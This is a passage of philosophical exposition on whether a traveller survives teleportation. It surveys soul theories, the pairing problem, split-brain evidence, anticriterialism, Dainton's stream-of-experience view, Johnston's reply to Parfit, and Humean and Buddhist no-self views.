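E. J. Lowe's version hardly involves a soul in the usual sense. Spackman (2013), in *Consciousness and the Prospects for Substance Dualism*, describes it as the view that a person is distinct from his or her body but has many of its attributes. Such a person has no immaterial part that might travel to Mars separately. Lowe thinks that you could survive the gradual replacement of every part of your body with artificial substitutes. But the teleporter leaves the traveller without a body for a while, and Lowe doesn't claim to know whether a person can exist without one, so his dualism doesn't settle whether the traveller survives.

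Thomas Aquinas started from Aristotle's *hylomorphism*, the theory that a living thing consists of matter and a form that organises it. The soul is this form, and it makes flesh and bones into a living human being. On Aquinas's account, the whole human being thinks, not the soul inside. Aristotle held that forms can't exist apart from the matter they organise, but Aquinas made an exception for the human soul, which he thought continues to exist, and even to think, after death. But he added that "my soul is not me", a remark that commentators still argue about, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

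Taken at face value, the remark implies that the traveller doesn't exist during the hour between the two cubicles, although his soul does. Swinburne objects that it also implies that the saints are not in heaven while their bodies are in the grave, so we can pray only to their souls. If the traveller's soul came to organise the matter on Mars, the result would plausibly be the traveller again, since on this theory his soul makes matter into his body. But the Replicator only puts cells in place. Aquinas thought that human souls come from God, and copying a body's arrangement doesn't thereby transfer the soul that organised it.

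Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, argues that a substance dualist who expects to survive an upload has to make implausible assumptions about how souls move from one object to another. A dualist who is sure that the teleporter kills also has to make assumptions about souls. Having a soul would not by itself settle whether you survive teleportation, which is a problem for the popular charge that fear of the teleporter shows belief in a soul.

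Immaterial souls would make the Branch-Line Case simpler. *Psychology and Fission*, a set of lecture slides, points out that an immaterial soul, unlike a brain, can't be split in two. When the scanner leaves the original alive, his soul is on Earth, on Mars, or in neither place. Whether he survives doesn't depend on whether there is another candidate for being him, and he can't turn out to be two people.

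### Why this soul and this body?

Your decision to raise a hand raises your hand and not your neighbour's. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thinks dualists can't explain why. If two people fire identical guns at the same moment and somebody dies, we can find out which gun fired the fatal shot from where each gun was and which way it pointed. But suppose the souls of identical twins, Joe and Moe, both decide to stand up. If souls aren't in space, Joe's soul is no nearer to Joe's body than to Moe's, so location can't explain why it moves Joe's body.

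Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, sets out this *pairing problem* roughly as follows:

1. If two things differ in what they can affect, they also differ in some other way, either in themselves or in how they are related to the things they affect.
2. If souls and brains act on each other, two exactly similar souls could control two exactly similar brains, one each.
3. Souls have no relation to their brains that could account for this.
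4. Therefore, souls and brains don't act on each other.

According to the lecture notes *Arguments against dualism*, Kim's objection arises from souls being outside space, and he raises it for souls acting on other souls as well as on bodies. It therefore differs from the older objection that souls are too unlike bodies to move them.

Dualists have several replies, which lead to different expectations about the teleporter. The simplest is that souls are located in space. Jain texts describe a soul that fills its own body as lamplight fills a room. (The Samkhya school in India held that every soul pervades the cosmos, but this would not help, because each soul would then be related to all bodies in the same way.) Kim objects that a soul with a location would be a physical thing. But Zimmerman mentions W. D. Hart's view that souls have a location and a kind of "psychic energy" but no mass,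 charge or spin, and such souls seem immaterial enough. If souls are in space, the traveller's soul was in a cubicle on Earth when the scanner started, and something other than the radio signal, which carries only a record of his cells, would have to take it to Mars.

John Foster and Peter Unger (who had earlier tied survival to the brain but later took dualism seriously) deny that powers must be general. They think a soul could have the power to act on one individual body but not on others of exactly the same kind. Such a soul would not help the traveller survive, because it could not act on the replica's body, which is a different individual, however similar. Shiller objects that if nothing explains why a mind is paired with a particular brain, it is strange that the pairing stays the same, since the mind might just as well control one brain on Monday and another on Tuesday.

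Alternatively, a brain might generate a soul with special properties that fit that brain. This would explain why the two stay paired. But if the fit depends only on what the brain is like, the traveller's soul fits the replica's brain, an exact copy, as well as it fitted his own. In the Branch-Line Case, it fits both brains at once.

Descartes spoke of a "union" of soul and body, which Kim says only names the mystery. Shiller is more generous, since scientists often postulate things they don't yet understand. Religious dualists can appeal to God, who might allow a decision to affect only one body. Biola University's *Why does my soul act on my particular body* suggests that when God wills the Red Sea to part, the Red Sea parts rather than the Mediterranean because that is the sea he willed to part. Perhaps, in the same way, my decision moves my arm because my arm is what I decided to move.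 But that assumes one arm is already mine, and if I am a soul, the pairing of soul and body was supposed to explain what makes it mine.

Shiller thinks the problem is worse inside the brain. To pick up a cup of tea, a soul would have to excite a particular, widely scattered group of neurons, and a moment later a different group. The neurons that control your feet don't differ systematically from those that control your hands except in what they are connected to. So even a soul inside your skull would have to keep twisting itself into a new and very complicated shape, or else have some other way of telling billions of similar cells apart. (Whether anything non-physical could move a neuron without violating causal closure is a separate worry.)

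Souls may exist even if nothing explains why each is paired with a particular body, but the lack of an explanation matters for survival. Berger, in *A Dilemma for the Soul Theory of Personal Identity*, asks why a soul would stay with the same body for eighty years while the body changes. A dualist could answer that the body or the psychology is continuous, but Berger argues that this continuity then accounts for survival and the soul adds nothing. Perhaps that is too quick, because continuity could explain where a soul goes without being what the person consists in, just as an owner's movements can explain where a dog goes without being what the dog consists in. Even so, a dualist who says this has to consult the body or the mind to predict whether anyone survives.

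### Can you keep your soul and lose yourself?

John Locke doubted that a soul would secure your survival even if you had one. In his most famous example, the soul of a prince enters the body of a cobbler, "carrying with it the consciousness of the prince's past life". Locke thinks everyone can see that the person in the cobbler's body is now the prince, but he attributes this to the consciousness rather than the soul. He also asks his readers to imagine that their soul once belonged to Nestor, who fought at Troy. If you remember nothing that Nestor did or thought, Locke sees no more reason to call you Nestor than if your body contained some of the atoms that were once in his.

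Leibniz has a similar case, which Berger retells. Suppose your soul could move into the body of the King of China, but the king would keep all his own memories, habits and opinions. Most people wouldn't want the trade. A traveller should likewise worry that his soul might reach Mars but end up in another passenger's replica, with that passenger's memories. It is hard to see what good that would do him.

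A dualist can answer that memory is only evidence of who someone is. Thomas Reid, who believed in souls, objected to Locke with a well-known story. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes the person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy, which is a contradiction. This refutes the simplest version of Locke's theory. Modern psychological theories avoid the contradiction by using overlapping chains of psychological connections, so Reid's story doesn't show that we need a soul to connect the general to the boy.

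The King of China case is also less clear than it looks, because our reluctance to make the trade could be explained in two ways. You might turn it down because you think the king wouldn't be you, or because you think he would be you but you would have lost everything you care about.

Kant's objection compares souls to elastic balls. When one ball hits another head-on, it passes on all its motion and stops. Kant imagines a row of souls that pass on their mental states in the same way, each giving all its memories to the next. The last soul would remember everything as though it had been there all along, so nobody would notice if this happened every night. The process resembles teleportation in that the mental states move on while the soul that had them stays behind.

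Critics of dualism use this to argue that you aren't a soul. If you were, they say, you would have no good reason to think that you existed yesterday, but you do have good reason to think so.

Locke could accept the row of souls, because he thought a succession of souls could make up a single person if the right memories were passed along. But a dualist who says this has given up the idea that the soul is what survives. Zimmerman notes that Locke's view also implies that one soul could justly be punished for what another did. Locke seems to have thought this would be just but not very kind, and he trusted God not to let souls be exchanged.

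Zimmerman prefers to reply that the same problem arises for bodies. A powerful demon could replace your body with a near-duplicate while you slept, and you can't prove that it didn't. Nobody concludes from this that you have no body, or that you can't know it is the one you had yesterday. He says that anyone who thinks there is a special problem about souls needs to explain what it is.

We may have better reason to think that we keep the same body overnight than that we keep the same soul. We know a good deal about what it would take to replace a body, and we know that this doesn't happen while people sleep. We know nothing comparable about souls. Swinburne's theory makes this worse, because he holds that any of an infinite number of other souls could have lived a life exactly like his. Still, this is a problem about how we *know* that we survive. We could survive by keeping our souls and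 have no way to check.

Kant also asked what would make two souls two rather than one. He thought that two things that are otherwise exactly alike can differ only in where they are, and Cartesian souls aren't anywhere. Swinburne replies that they just differ. When an audience member at his lecture asked what makes a soul the same soul over time, he answered that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that souls are "ultimates". He compared them to electrons, which some physicists think can be distinct without differing in any property, though he admitted that other physicists disagree.

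It may be reasonable to treat the identity of souls over time as a brute fact. But someone who does so can't also complain that materialists fail to say what makes a body or a person the same over time. As Berger points out, if identity can be a brute fact about souls, it can also be a brute fact about people without souls.

### From survival to the soul

Some dualists argue in the other direction, starting from beliefs about survival that most of us share and concluding that we must have souls.

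Reid thought that the identity of ordinary objects is loose, and that we call a repaired ship the same ship because it is convenient. He thought that a person's identity is perfect and has no degrees. A man who loses an arm is as much himself as before, and Reid joked that if the arm were part of the person, it would be entitled to a share of his estate. He concluded that persons have no parts and, since every body has parts, that persons aren't bodies.

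An animalist can reply that you are still yourself without an arm because you can survive losing it, not because it was never part of you. A cat that loses its tail is still the same cat, even though the tail was part of it. Parfit rejects the claim that personal identity has no degrees or borderline cases. And even if Reid were right that persons have no parts, they might still be physical. Roderick Chisholm, for example, seriously considered the hypothesis that a person is a single tiny particle somewhere in the brain, though hardly anyone believes this.

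Geoffrey Madell's argument concerns experiences. Think of a particular toothache that somebody will have next year. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The toothache will either be mine or not be mine. It can't be partly mine.
2. Any continuity of body or mind between me and the person with the toothache is a matter of degree.
3. So what makes the toothache mine is not an amount of continuity.
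4. So there must be an immaterial self whose toothache it is or isn't.

The opening claim is very hard to give up when you imagine the pain. You can expect a mild or short toothache, but it is hard to know how to expect one that is halfway to being yours. Parfit gives up the claim anyway, because he thinks the question of whether a future pain will be yours can be empty.

A materialist can also object to the third step. Something that varies by degree can still have a sharp boundary, as temperature does at the point where water freezes, so there might be an exact amount of brain that you need to survive. This is a strange view, but it isn't contradictory, and believers in souls have to accept a sharp line too.

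The last step is the weakest. Madell says that his experiences belong together because they all have the "irreducible and unanalyzable property of 'mineness'" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But a property isn't a soul, so someone could agree that it is always a plain fact whether an experience is mine without believing in souls. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, for example, holds that personal identity is unanalysable but rejects Swinburne's view that we are immaterial souls.

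Swinburne tries to close this gap with a thought experiment about surgery. Surgeons treat some severe epilepsy by removing a cerebral hemisphere, and whichever one they remove, the patient's memories and character stay largely the same. Swinburne imagines a mad surgeon who removes both of Alexandra's hemispheres and puts each into a different body. Afterwards there are two people, Alex with the left hemisphere and Sandra with the right. Each remembers Alexandra's life and claims to be Alexandra, but they can't both be right, because they are two people.

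In the version in *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?* (The Philosophers' Magazine), the surgeon tells Alexandra beforehand that he will kill one of the two resulting women, and that she may choose which. She wants to live, but she can know where every neuron is going and what both women will remember and still seem not to know which choice would save her.

The argument from this story to the soul runs as follows:

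1. There is a truth about whether Alexandra survives, and as whom.
2. The facts about where her physical parts go, and about everyone's memories and character, don't settle it.
3. If a thing has only physical parts, the facts about its parts, their properties, their arrangement and their history settle which thing it is.
4. So Alexandra has a part that isn't physical, and she survives as whoever has it.

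The third claim is what Swinburne calls the principle of the identity of composites. He illustrates it with a parked car. He says it makes no sense to suppose that a different car could have stood there instead, made of all the same parts in the same arrangement and with the same history. If people were like that, he thinks, Alexandra would have nothing left to wonder about. Someone who believes in further facts but not in souls has to say that people aren't like cars in this respect, even though they too are made only of physical parts.

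Many materialists reject the second claim. An animalist will say that the surgeon has only moved two pieces of an organ, so neither Alex nor Sandra is Alexandra, just as receiving a kidney doesn't turn someone into the donor. Someone who accepts a non-branching condition will also say that neither woman is Alexandra, because there are two of them. On both views, the physical and psychological facts are enough to settle that Alexandra dies, and her choice doesn't matter.

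Parfit rejects the first claim. Hasker has no wish to help materialists, but he also rejects it for the sake of argument because he thinks Swinburne is begging the question. Swinburne writes that "surely" there is a truth about whether Alexandra will survive, and Hasker calls this "persuasion, not argument". Swinburne adds that we can suppose without contradiction that someone survives a brain operation. That is true, but his opponents deny only that there is always an answer in cases like this one.

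Hasker imagines a creature called Tubby, who thinks as well as any of us and expects to split in two. Both halves will be conscious throughout and will carry on his life, though neither will be identical with him. If Tubby hears that one of them is going to die, he is sorry, but he doesn't worry about which one he will be. Hasker thinks Alexandra would feel much better if she thought about herself this way.

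Swinburne argues against the suggestion that each woman is partly Alexandra. Suppose that Alex will win a million dollars and Sandra will be kidnapped and tortured. If Alexandra will be partly each of them, she should expect a future that is partly delightful and partly terrible. But nobody will have such a future, because neither woman will feel what the other feels.

This seems to refute anyone who expects to live a blend of the two lives. But Hasker replies that Alexandra needn't expect a blend. She can look forward to Alex's good fortune and dread Sandra's torture because both will be carrying on her life. That may not be enough to make sense of her fear, since a person about to be tortured usually wants to know whether *she* will feel it, and adopting Tubby's attitude means giving up that question.

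Swinburne must also answer Parfit's range of cases, since his theory implies that replacing one more neuron can make the difference between you and somebody else. He says that this is at least comprehensible, and that small causes often have large effects, as when a butterfly's wings set off a hurricane. But we can see a hurricane and study how small disturbances grow into one. If a soul departs when the surgeon replaces the forty-billionth neuron, we will never be able to observe any difference.

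A soul wouldn't help Alexandra much on the morning of her operation either. As Hasker points out, she would still have to guess where it was going. If it goes with Sandra, Alexandra can wonder why Alex is conscious at all and, if Alex has a new soul, why that soul should seem to remember Alexandra's childhood.

All three arguments depend on the belief that survival is all or nothing, and Zimmerman explains why that belief is so hard to give up. Botanists can decide whether to call an acorn an oak tree. If people were like trees, our community could likewise decide exactly when a person begins or ends. But it is disturbing to think that a change in how other people talk could affect whether "I" refers to something that will be alive next week. Chisholm and Swinburne take this discomfort as evidence that we aren't ordinary physical objects. Zimmerman is sympathetic, but thinks the discomfort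 alone supports only the more modest conclusion that we don't know what kind of thing we are.

Another argument from survival to the soul needs only the *possibility* of surviving. Swinburne points to reports of near-death experiences, in which patients say that they floated above the operating table. Whether or not these reports are true, he says, we understand them and find no contradiction in them, so it is probably possible to exist without a body. A body couldn't exist without itself, so he concludes that you aren't your body. Lowe argues similarly that you could survive having all your nerve cells gradually replaced by electronic circuits, but your biological nervous system couldn't, so you aren't your nervous system.

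Zimmerman answers the argument from disembodiment by pointing out that you can just as easily imagine being a mere organism, which couldn't exist without a body. So imagination supports two views that can't both be right. A materialist who ties survival to the brain can answer Lowe's argument by denying that you would survive the full exchange, or by saying that your nervous system also survives and ends up made of circuits. Lowe's reasons for thinking that *you* would survive come from imagining the case, and people who imagine it don't all agree.

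### One skull, two streams

Surgeons have already divided brains, though without moving the halves to new bodies. Since the 1940s, they have treated some severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga tested patients after this operation. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. When the researchers flashed a picture on the left, a patient would typically say he had seen nothing, while his left hand picked out the matching object.

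Split-brain cases drew Parfit into philosophy, and he uses a simplified, imaginary version of them against the Ego Theory. A patient stares at the middle of a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other. When asked how many colours he can see, he writes "Only one" with both hands. When asked which colour, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other.

Parfit concludes that the patient has two streams of consciousness, seeing only red in one and only blue in the other. The Ego is supposed to hold a person's experiences together. But if a single Ego has all the experiences in both streams, it can't explain why seeing red goes with moving one hand and seeing blue with moving the other. The Ego Theorist would have to say that there are two subjects, neither of which is the patient himself. Parfit asks why anyone should believe in such subjects. He thinks this is a strong argument,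 but doesn't call it a refutation.

More recent experiments have complicated the evidence. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues published tests of two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Both could report an object anywhere in the visual field and locate it fairly accurately, whether they answered in words, with the left hand or with the right. But they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation splits perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

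Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and others objected that two separate minds could produce the same results. One hemisphere can give the other a hint, for instance through a slight movement, and each has some control over the hand on its own side. How much the surgeon has cut also matters. In 2025 Tyler Santander and colleagues reported brain scans showing that about a centimetre of intact fibres at the back of the corpus callosum can keep activity in the two hemispheres coordinated, while a complete cut largely disrupts it. But coordinated activity isn't the same as a single consciousness, so the scans don't settle whether Pinto or his critics are right.

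Parfit's claim that the division of one stream of consciousness into two "has already happened" is now less certain than it seemed in 1987. But Pinto's interpretation also raises a difficulty for believers in simple souls. Dualists have often argued that each of us must have a single mind because we can compare what we see with what we hear. Franz Brentano said that a blind man and a deaf man can't compare colours with sounds by sitting together. If Pinto is right, each of his patients is a single perceiver who sees two pictures but can't compare them.

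Brown treats split brains as a real-world case that substance dualism struggles to explain. Some dualists have said that the soul is connected only to the hemisphere that controls speech and that the other works without consciousness. Parfit answers that a patient whose dominant hemisphere has been destroyed can still use the other to respond to questions at about the level of a three-year-old, and three-year-olds are conscious. An emergent dualist might say that cutting a brain in two can produce a second soul, since brains produce souls. But then it is odd that patients mostly live as one person and that neither they nor their families notice a second person.

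The most promising answer is that one soul has both streams of experience but can no longer unite them because the brain is damaged. Parfit will object that the soul then doesn't explain why some experiences are joined and others aren't. A dualist can accept this and say that the brain explains it. The soul would still explain whose experiences they all are, both today and after the next operation, and that is all the traveller wanted a soul to explain.

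## Is there a third option besides the body and the soul?

There are alternatives to the popular charge that if the traveller dies even though the replica matches him in every quality, he must have lost either his particular body or a soul. Some philosophers think a stream of experience has to continue, and others think no set of conditions guarantees survival. There is also an old view that nobody survives in the way people suppose, even overnight.

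### Survival without a formula

Merricks (1998), in *There Are No Criteria of Identity Over Time*, rejects most other parties' assumption that there is a *criterion* of identity over time. A criterion is a necessary and sufficient condition for someone existing at one time to be someone existing at another. It must also be informative, meaning that you can tell in principle whether it holds without already assuming who is who. "You will be whoever is identical with you" is true but uninformative. The view that there are no such criteria is called *anticriterialism*.

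Merricks accepts that we have evidence about who is who. He recognises his small daughter every day by her looks, her voice and her habits. If aliens took her while she was in the next room and left an exact duplicate, he would have the same evidence and would wrongly take the duplicate for his daughter. If she lost her memory, much of the evidence would be gone, but she would still be his daughter. So the evidence is good, but it neither guarantees that she is the same child nor is required for her to be.

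Someone who believes in criteria can agree and say that a deeper fact, such as an unbroken biological life, does guarantee identity. Merricks's argument against this goes roughly as follows:

1. It is one fact that somebody this morning is continuous in body and mind with the person who went to bed. It is another fact that he *is* the person who went to bed.
2. Neither fact had to obtain.
3. When two such facts are distinct, we should assume that they can come apart unless we have a reason to think otherwise.
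4. We have no good reason to think otherwise here.
5. So we should assume that continuity and identity can come apart.

Sometimes we do have a reason. Anyone who understands the words can see why a flat figure with three sides must have three angles. But nobody would accept, without a reason, that the Pacific must be larger than the Atlantic if and only if Columbus sailed to North America. Merricks thinks proposed criteria of identity are more like the claim about the oceans.

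The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and Merricks admits that he hasn't answered every possible argument for every particular criterion. An animalist may think she has a reason to accept her criterion, because she knows what kind of thing an animal is. Merricks replies that knowing what makes something a cat, perhaps its DNA, doesn't tell you what it takes for that cat to keep existing.

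He also thinks there are limits on what you could become. You can't be a hatbox tomorrow, because you are essentially a person. And if you eat, breathe and avoid being hit by a train, these things help to explain why you will exist next week, even though they don't provide a formula for survival.

In *How to Live Forever without Saving your Soul* (2001), Merricks says that he is identical with his body, not a soul, and that he will cease to exist some time after he dies. He also believes in the resurrection. Van Inwagen, who shares his faith and his materialism, thought that God would have to preserve some remnant of each of us. Merricks thinks God could bring him back without one, because God first created him in particular without any earlier body or mind to continue, and could do so again. *Recent Work on Identity* describes rejecting both criteria of identity and dualism as possible but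 uncommon.

Anticriterialism alone doesn't imply that the teleporter kills, or that it doesn't. If Merricks is right, you can't show that the traveller survives by pointing out that his psychology continues, or that he dies by pointing out that his body doesn't. The Branch-Line Case also no longer threatens a contradiction, because on his view being copied doesn't guarantee that the man on Mars is the traveller, so he can be somebody else when the man on Earth is still alive. But the traveller still has little to guide him in deciding whether to press the button, because all our evidence about survival comes from people whose bodies and minds continued together, and the teleporter separates the two.

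### Could someone have replaced you overnight?

Zimmerman attacked this position in his 1998 paper "Criteria of Identity and the 'Identity Mystics'". He argued that if no facts about particles guarantee that a person persists, two worlds could match particle for particle, yet one person could live for eighty years in the first while a series of short-lived people replace one another in the second. Langford (2017), in *A Defence of Anti-Criterialism*, quotes Zimmerman's verdict that this is "too wild to countenance as a possibility". Langford accepts the possibility and gives his own example, in which a cat called Tibbles loses a hair and ceases to exist. Another cat takes her place, grows a new hair and digests the mouse that was in Tibbles's stomach.

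Langford agrees that it would be absurd to think this ever happens, but he says it doesn't follow that it *couldn't* happen. The story about Tibbles makes sense, unlike a ball that is both red all over and green all over. If critics say the story is impossible because continuity guarantees identity, they are assuming what they set out to prove.

Merricks (2003), in *Maximality and Consciousness*, argues separately that atoms determine less than people think. In his example, a conscious woman loses one atom from a finger. The remaining atoms had the same arrangement just before the loss, but Merricks doesn't think they composed a second conscious being inside her then. So the same arrangement of atoms can compose a conscious being at one time and not at another. An opponent can answer that atoms outside the arrangement make the difference, since one more atom was attached to the finger before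 the loss. Merricks thinks atoms elsewhere shouldn't matter to whether someone persists, which is another point on which he and defenders of the closest-continuer theory disagree.

Zimmerman's other objection is harder to answer. If no kind of continuity guarantees identity, how do you know that you are the person who went to bed? An anticriterialist can say that a law of nature links identity to continuity, although the law could have been different. But we can't observe identity as we observe colour, so Zimmerman objects that we could never tell a world with this law from a world without it.

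Langford suggests that we choose between possible laws as we choose between theories that fit the same observations. Suppose that two people, Sam and Tom, appear to spend the day in a room. Several hypotheses fit everything we can see:

- Human beings at different times are identical if and only if they are biologically continuous, so there are two people.
- All human beings at different times are identical, so there is only one person, who is in two places at once.
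- No human beings at different times are identical, so a huge number of people pass through the room.
- Nothing ties human identity to anything else, so there could be any number.

The hypothesis that a single person is in two places requires the fewest people, but it conflicts with common sense and biology. The last hypothesis makes every case of survival an inexplicable coincidence. The biological law also helps with ordinary explanations. If Sam is avoiding Tom, the simplest explanation is that Sam remembers Tom being rude yesterday, which requires both men to have existed yesterday.

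This is a reasonable defence of what we believe about Sam and Tom. If the biological law holds, it also implies that the traveller dies, since his life doesn't continue in the replica. But Langford concedes that a law based on psychological continuity would account for ordinary cases equally well. The two laws disagree about the teleporter, so the traveller can't yet use Langford's method to decide which to believe.

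Langford adds that people who accept criteria of identity have the same trouble, because they can't observe that identity goes with biological continuity either. They might reply that this is part of what "human being" means. He answers with an invented animal, the tiguin, which by definition persists whenever there is a tiger in some place at one time and a penguin there at another. Defining the word this way doesn't make anything survive the change from tiger to penguin.

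Anticriterialism doesn't commit Merricks to believing in souls. He doesn't add an immaterial thing to the world, and he holds the same view about everything that lasts, so if the view implied that people have souls, it would imply that trees and tables have them too. It does share one awkward feature with belief in the soul, since something could replace you every night without anyone being able to tell, as in Kant's row of souls.

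Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, would object that only an independent thing such as a Cartesian Ego could have an identity that doesn't consist in other facts. His comparisons with nations and audio systems give this some support, because people partly decide what counts as the same nation or audio system. It is less obvious that they decide what counts as the same cat, so Merricks can fairly ask for a further argument.

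### An unbroken stream of experience

The British philosopher Barry Dainton makes a more definite proposal. Although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts him among the psychological-continuity theorists, he bases his account in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008) on experience rather than memory or character. When you listen to a tune, you hear each note give way to the next, not just one note after another. Dainton thinks this felt flow joins the moments of a waking day into a single stream of consciousness.

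Suppose a machine slowly erases your memories and changes your character while you stay awake. If your experience continues without a break, it is hard to believe that at some point it stops being yours and becomes somebody else's. This suggests that a person can survive as long as their stream of experience continues, even if little else about their mind stays the same.

The obvious difficulty is dreamless sleep. If you exist only while your stream of consciousness continues, you cease to exist every night, and whoever is lying in your bed then isn't you. Some faint experience may continue even in deep sleep, but it would be rash to make everyone's survival depend on that, and general anaesthesia makes it harder to believe.

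Dainton's solution is to require that the *capacity* for experience continues, whether or not it is being used, just as a French speaker keeps her French when she stops talking. Two capacities, such as sight and hearing, belong to one person at a given time if using both would produce a single experience of seeing and hearing together. Earlier and later capacities belong to one person, roughly, if they are linked so that they would have produced one unbroken stream of experience had they been active throughout. On this view, you were the person asleep in your bed last night because your brain could have kept you awake all night.

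Anaesthesia is a slightly harder case, because shouting will wake a sleeper but not a patient under a deep anaesthetic. Still, the drug seems only to block the capacity for experience, much as a gag stops someone from talking without making her forget the language. The capacity returns when the drug wears off, without anyone having to rebuild it.

### When the brain falls silent

To repair the part of the aorta that supplies the head, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to around 18 or 20 degrees Celsius and stop the circulation. As the brain cools, the electrical activity picked up by electrodes on the scalp slows, breaks into bursts and can disappear. After the repair, the surgeons restore the blood flow and warm the patient.

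Most of these patients wake up with their memories and character intact, but the procedure is dangerous. Lars Svensson and colleagues reviewed 656 cases in 1993 and found that 7 per cent of the patients had suffered strokes. Strokes became more common when the circulation had stopped for more than about forty minutes, and deaths rose sharply after about sixty-five. Some other patients are confused for a while or have trouble with their memory.

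Scalp electrodes can miss activity deep in the brain, so a flat trace doesn't prove that every neuron has stopped firing. But there is no good reason to think a stream of experience continues in a brain this cold, with no blood flow. The recoveries therefore show that memory and character can outlast brain activity, presumably because they depend on the brain's structure.

These operations don't strictly prove that the same person wakes up. The patient will say that she is the woman who went into the operating theatre, but so would a replica. Still, hardly anyone doubts that she is the same person, and a theory on which she died on the table would need very strong arguments. That counts heavily against the simple view that a person survives only if her stream of consciousness never stops.

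It also tests the idea of a capacity for experience. At 18 degrees and with no blood, her brain can't produce any experience until somebody warms it. Dainton's defenders can say that her brain still has the capacity in a broader sense, because warmth and blood are enough to bring experience back. But if needing outside help doesn't matter, it's unclear why the record on its way to Mars doesn't have the capacity too, since it will also lead to experience with the help of a replicator.

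The natural answer is that the patient's brain still has the structure that produces experience, just as a cold engine is still an engine, while the record only describes such a structure. That seems right, but it brings Dainton's view closer to the bodily one, since in this case the brain preserves the capacity.

In Parfit's story, the traveller loses consciousness and the scanner then burns his brain. His stream of consciousness stops, and for a while nothing on Earth or Mars could produce experience. So on Dainton's view the traveller seems to die. Dainton's reason differs from the animalist's, and so do some of his other verdicts. Someone who agrees with Dainton could accept Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons with silicon, if consciousness continued throughout, and still refuse to use the teleporter.

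Ordinary brains can produce Dainton's streams of consciousness, and an anaesthetist can interrupt them with a drug. A critic could fairly object that the stream is a soul if it could either move to Mars or fail to, with no difference in any brain or experience, but Dainton doesn't need a stream like that.

### Johnston on caring about ordinary survival

Someone may grant that survival consists in nothing more than bodies and minds carrying on, and still dread the teleporter. Parfit thinks that this dread is a mistake. He summarizes one of his arguments like this:

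1. Your identity over time is nothing more than a set of other facts, such as facts about bodies and minds.
2. When a fact is nothing more than a set of others, it has no importance of its own, and only the others can matter.
3. So personal identity can't be what matters.

Parfit illustrates this with an operation. Suppose you are paralysed and your identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons can put your head on your twin's body. If a person is a body, you will die, and your twin will wake up believing he is you. But your death would consist only in your head getting a new body. You wouldn't mind that if you were sure you would survive it, so Parfit says you shouldn't mind it just because it is called death.

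The philosopher Mark Johnston calls this an argument "from below" and answers it with one "from above". The small facts may matter *because* of what they add up to. You may want your heart and lungs to keep working only because that keeps you alive. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, gives the example of a painting, which can be valuable in itself even though the paint and canvas aren't.

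Johnston adds that if physicalism is true, Parfit's second premise implies that nothing matters, including pain, because every fact consists in facts about particles and no particle matters in itself. He takes this as a reason to reject the premise.

Parfit replies that he means a narrower kind of case. If you already know that several trees are growing together on a hill, learning that they form a copse tells you only about the word "copse". He thinks the same is true of learning that someone survives, if you already know all about the continuities. Facts about particles are different, because you could know how every particle in a man's body moved, and understand all our words, and still not be able to work out everything about him.

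Hidalgo reports Johnston's answer that we can't discover what persons are just by thinking about our words. Parfit himself said that good evidence of reincarnation would have supported belief in something like a soul. If we need evidence to learn what persons are, then "she survived" doesn't just redescribe the continuities the way "copse" redescribes the trees. Hidalgo mostly sides with Parfit here but thinks Parfit never adequately answered Johnston's point. Olson, in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival*, also denies that reductionism implies that identity is unimportant.

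Parfit has one strong example, a patient who will never be conscious again. It is hard to see why it should be good for this patient that his heart keeps beating, merely because we can then correctly call him "alive". But the example shows only that staying alive can lose its value when there is no more experience to come, and it leaves open whether identity matters when there is.

Johnston's reply doesn't settle whether the teleporter kills. If we add the view that survival requires your brain, the traveller dies and has a good reason to mind. Nobody could fairly call this a belief in the soul, because Johnston starts by granting that there is no extra thing. Parfit would object that the reply treats language as more important than reality.

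Johnston later moved much further from common sense. According to the *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death*, his 2010 book denies that selves exist and allows that we might survive as our own clones. If so, the traveller might also survive as his replica.

### Nobody in the cubicle

The remaining possibility is that nothing persists in the way the traveller hopes. David Hume wrote in 1739 that he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, whenever he looked for his self. He concluded that a person is a constantly changing bundle of perceptions. He said that in sound sleep, when he has no perceptions, he "may truly be said not to exist".

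If Hume is right, the traveller already goes through something like teleportation every night when he sleeps. Hume thought that we imagine a lasting self because our perceptions resemble and cause one another. The replica's perceptions also resemble the traveller's and result from them, so the same habit of mind would lead us to regard the two as one man. Hume soon admitted that he was dissatisfied with his account of what joins perceptions together, but he didn't return to the idea of a soul.

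Buddhist philosophers had reached a similar view long before. Parfit quotes a text that says of the mind and body, "But here there is no person to be found". He thinks this goes too far. It is right to say that there were never any witches, only persecuted women, but he thinks people do exist, in the way that nations do.

Hidalgo defends the stronger claim, following the philosopher Mark Siderits. A person has parts, such as a body, feelings and thoughts. The person can't be those parts, because the person is one thing and they are many. But if the person is something else, all its features seem to come from the parts, so there is no need to suppose that it exists as well. Only the parts are real. The same argument implies that chariots and laptops aren't real either, which is hard to accept, and an animalist will say that a living body does things that none of its parts can do alone.

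On this account, "I will be here tomorrow" is still true in a practical sense. Believing it makes us save money and see the doctor, which reduces suffering. We should judge such conventions by their results, just as we prefer the germ theory of disease to the theory of humours because it helps us treat people.

This suggests that, strictly speaking, nobody gets into the cubicle and nobody dies there. There is only a series of physical and mental events, linked at one point by a radio signal. Whether to call the man on Mars the traveller depends on which convention would work best. Our present convention developed without teleporters, but a society that used them every day might do well to let the man on Mars keep the traveller's marriage, debts and promises.

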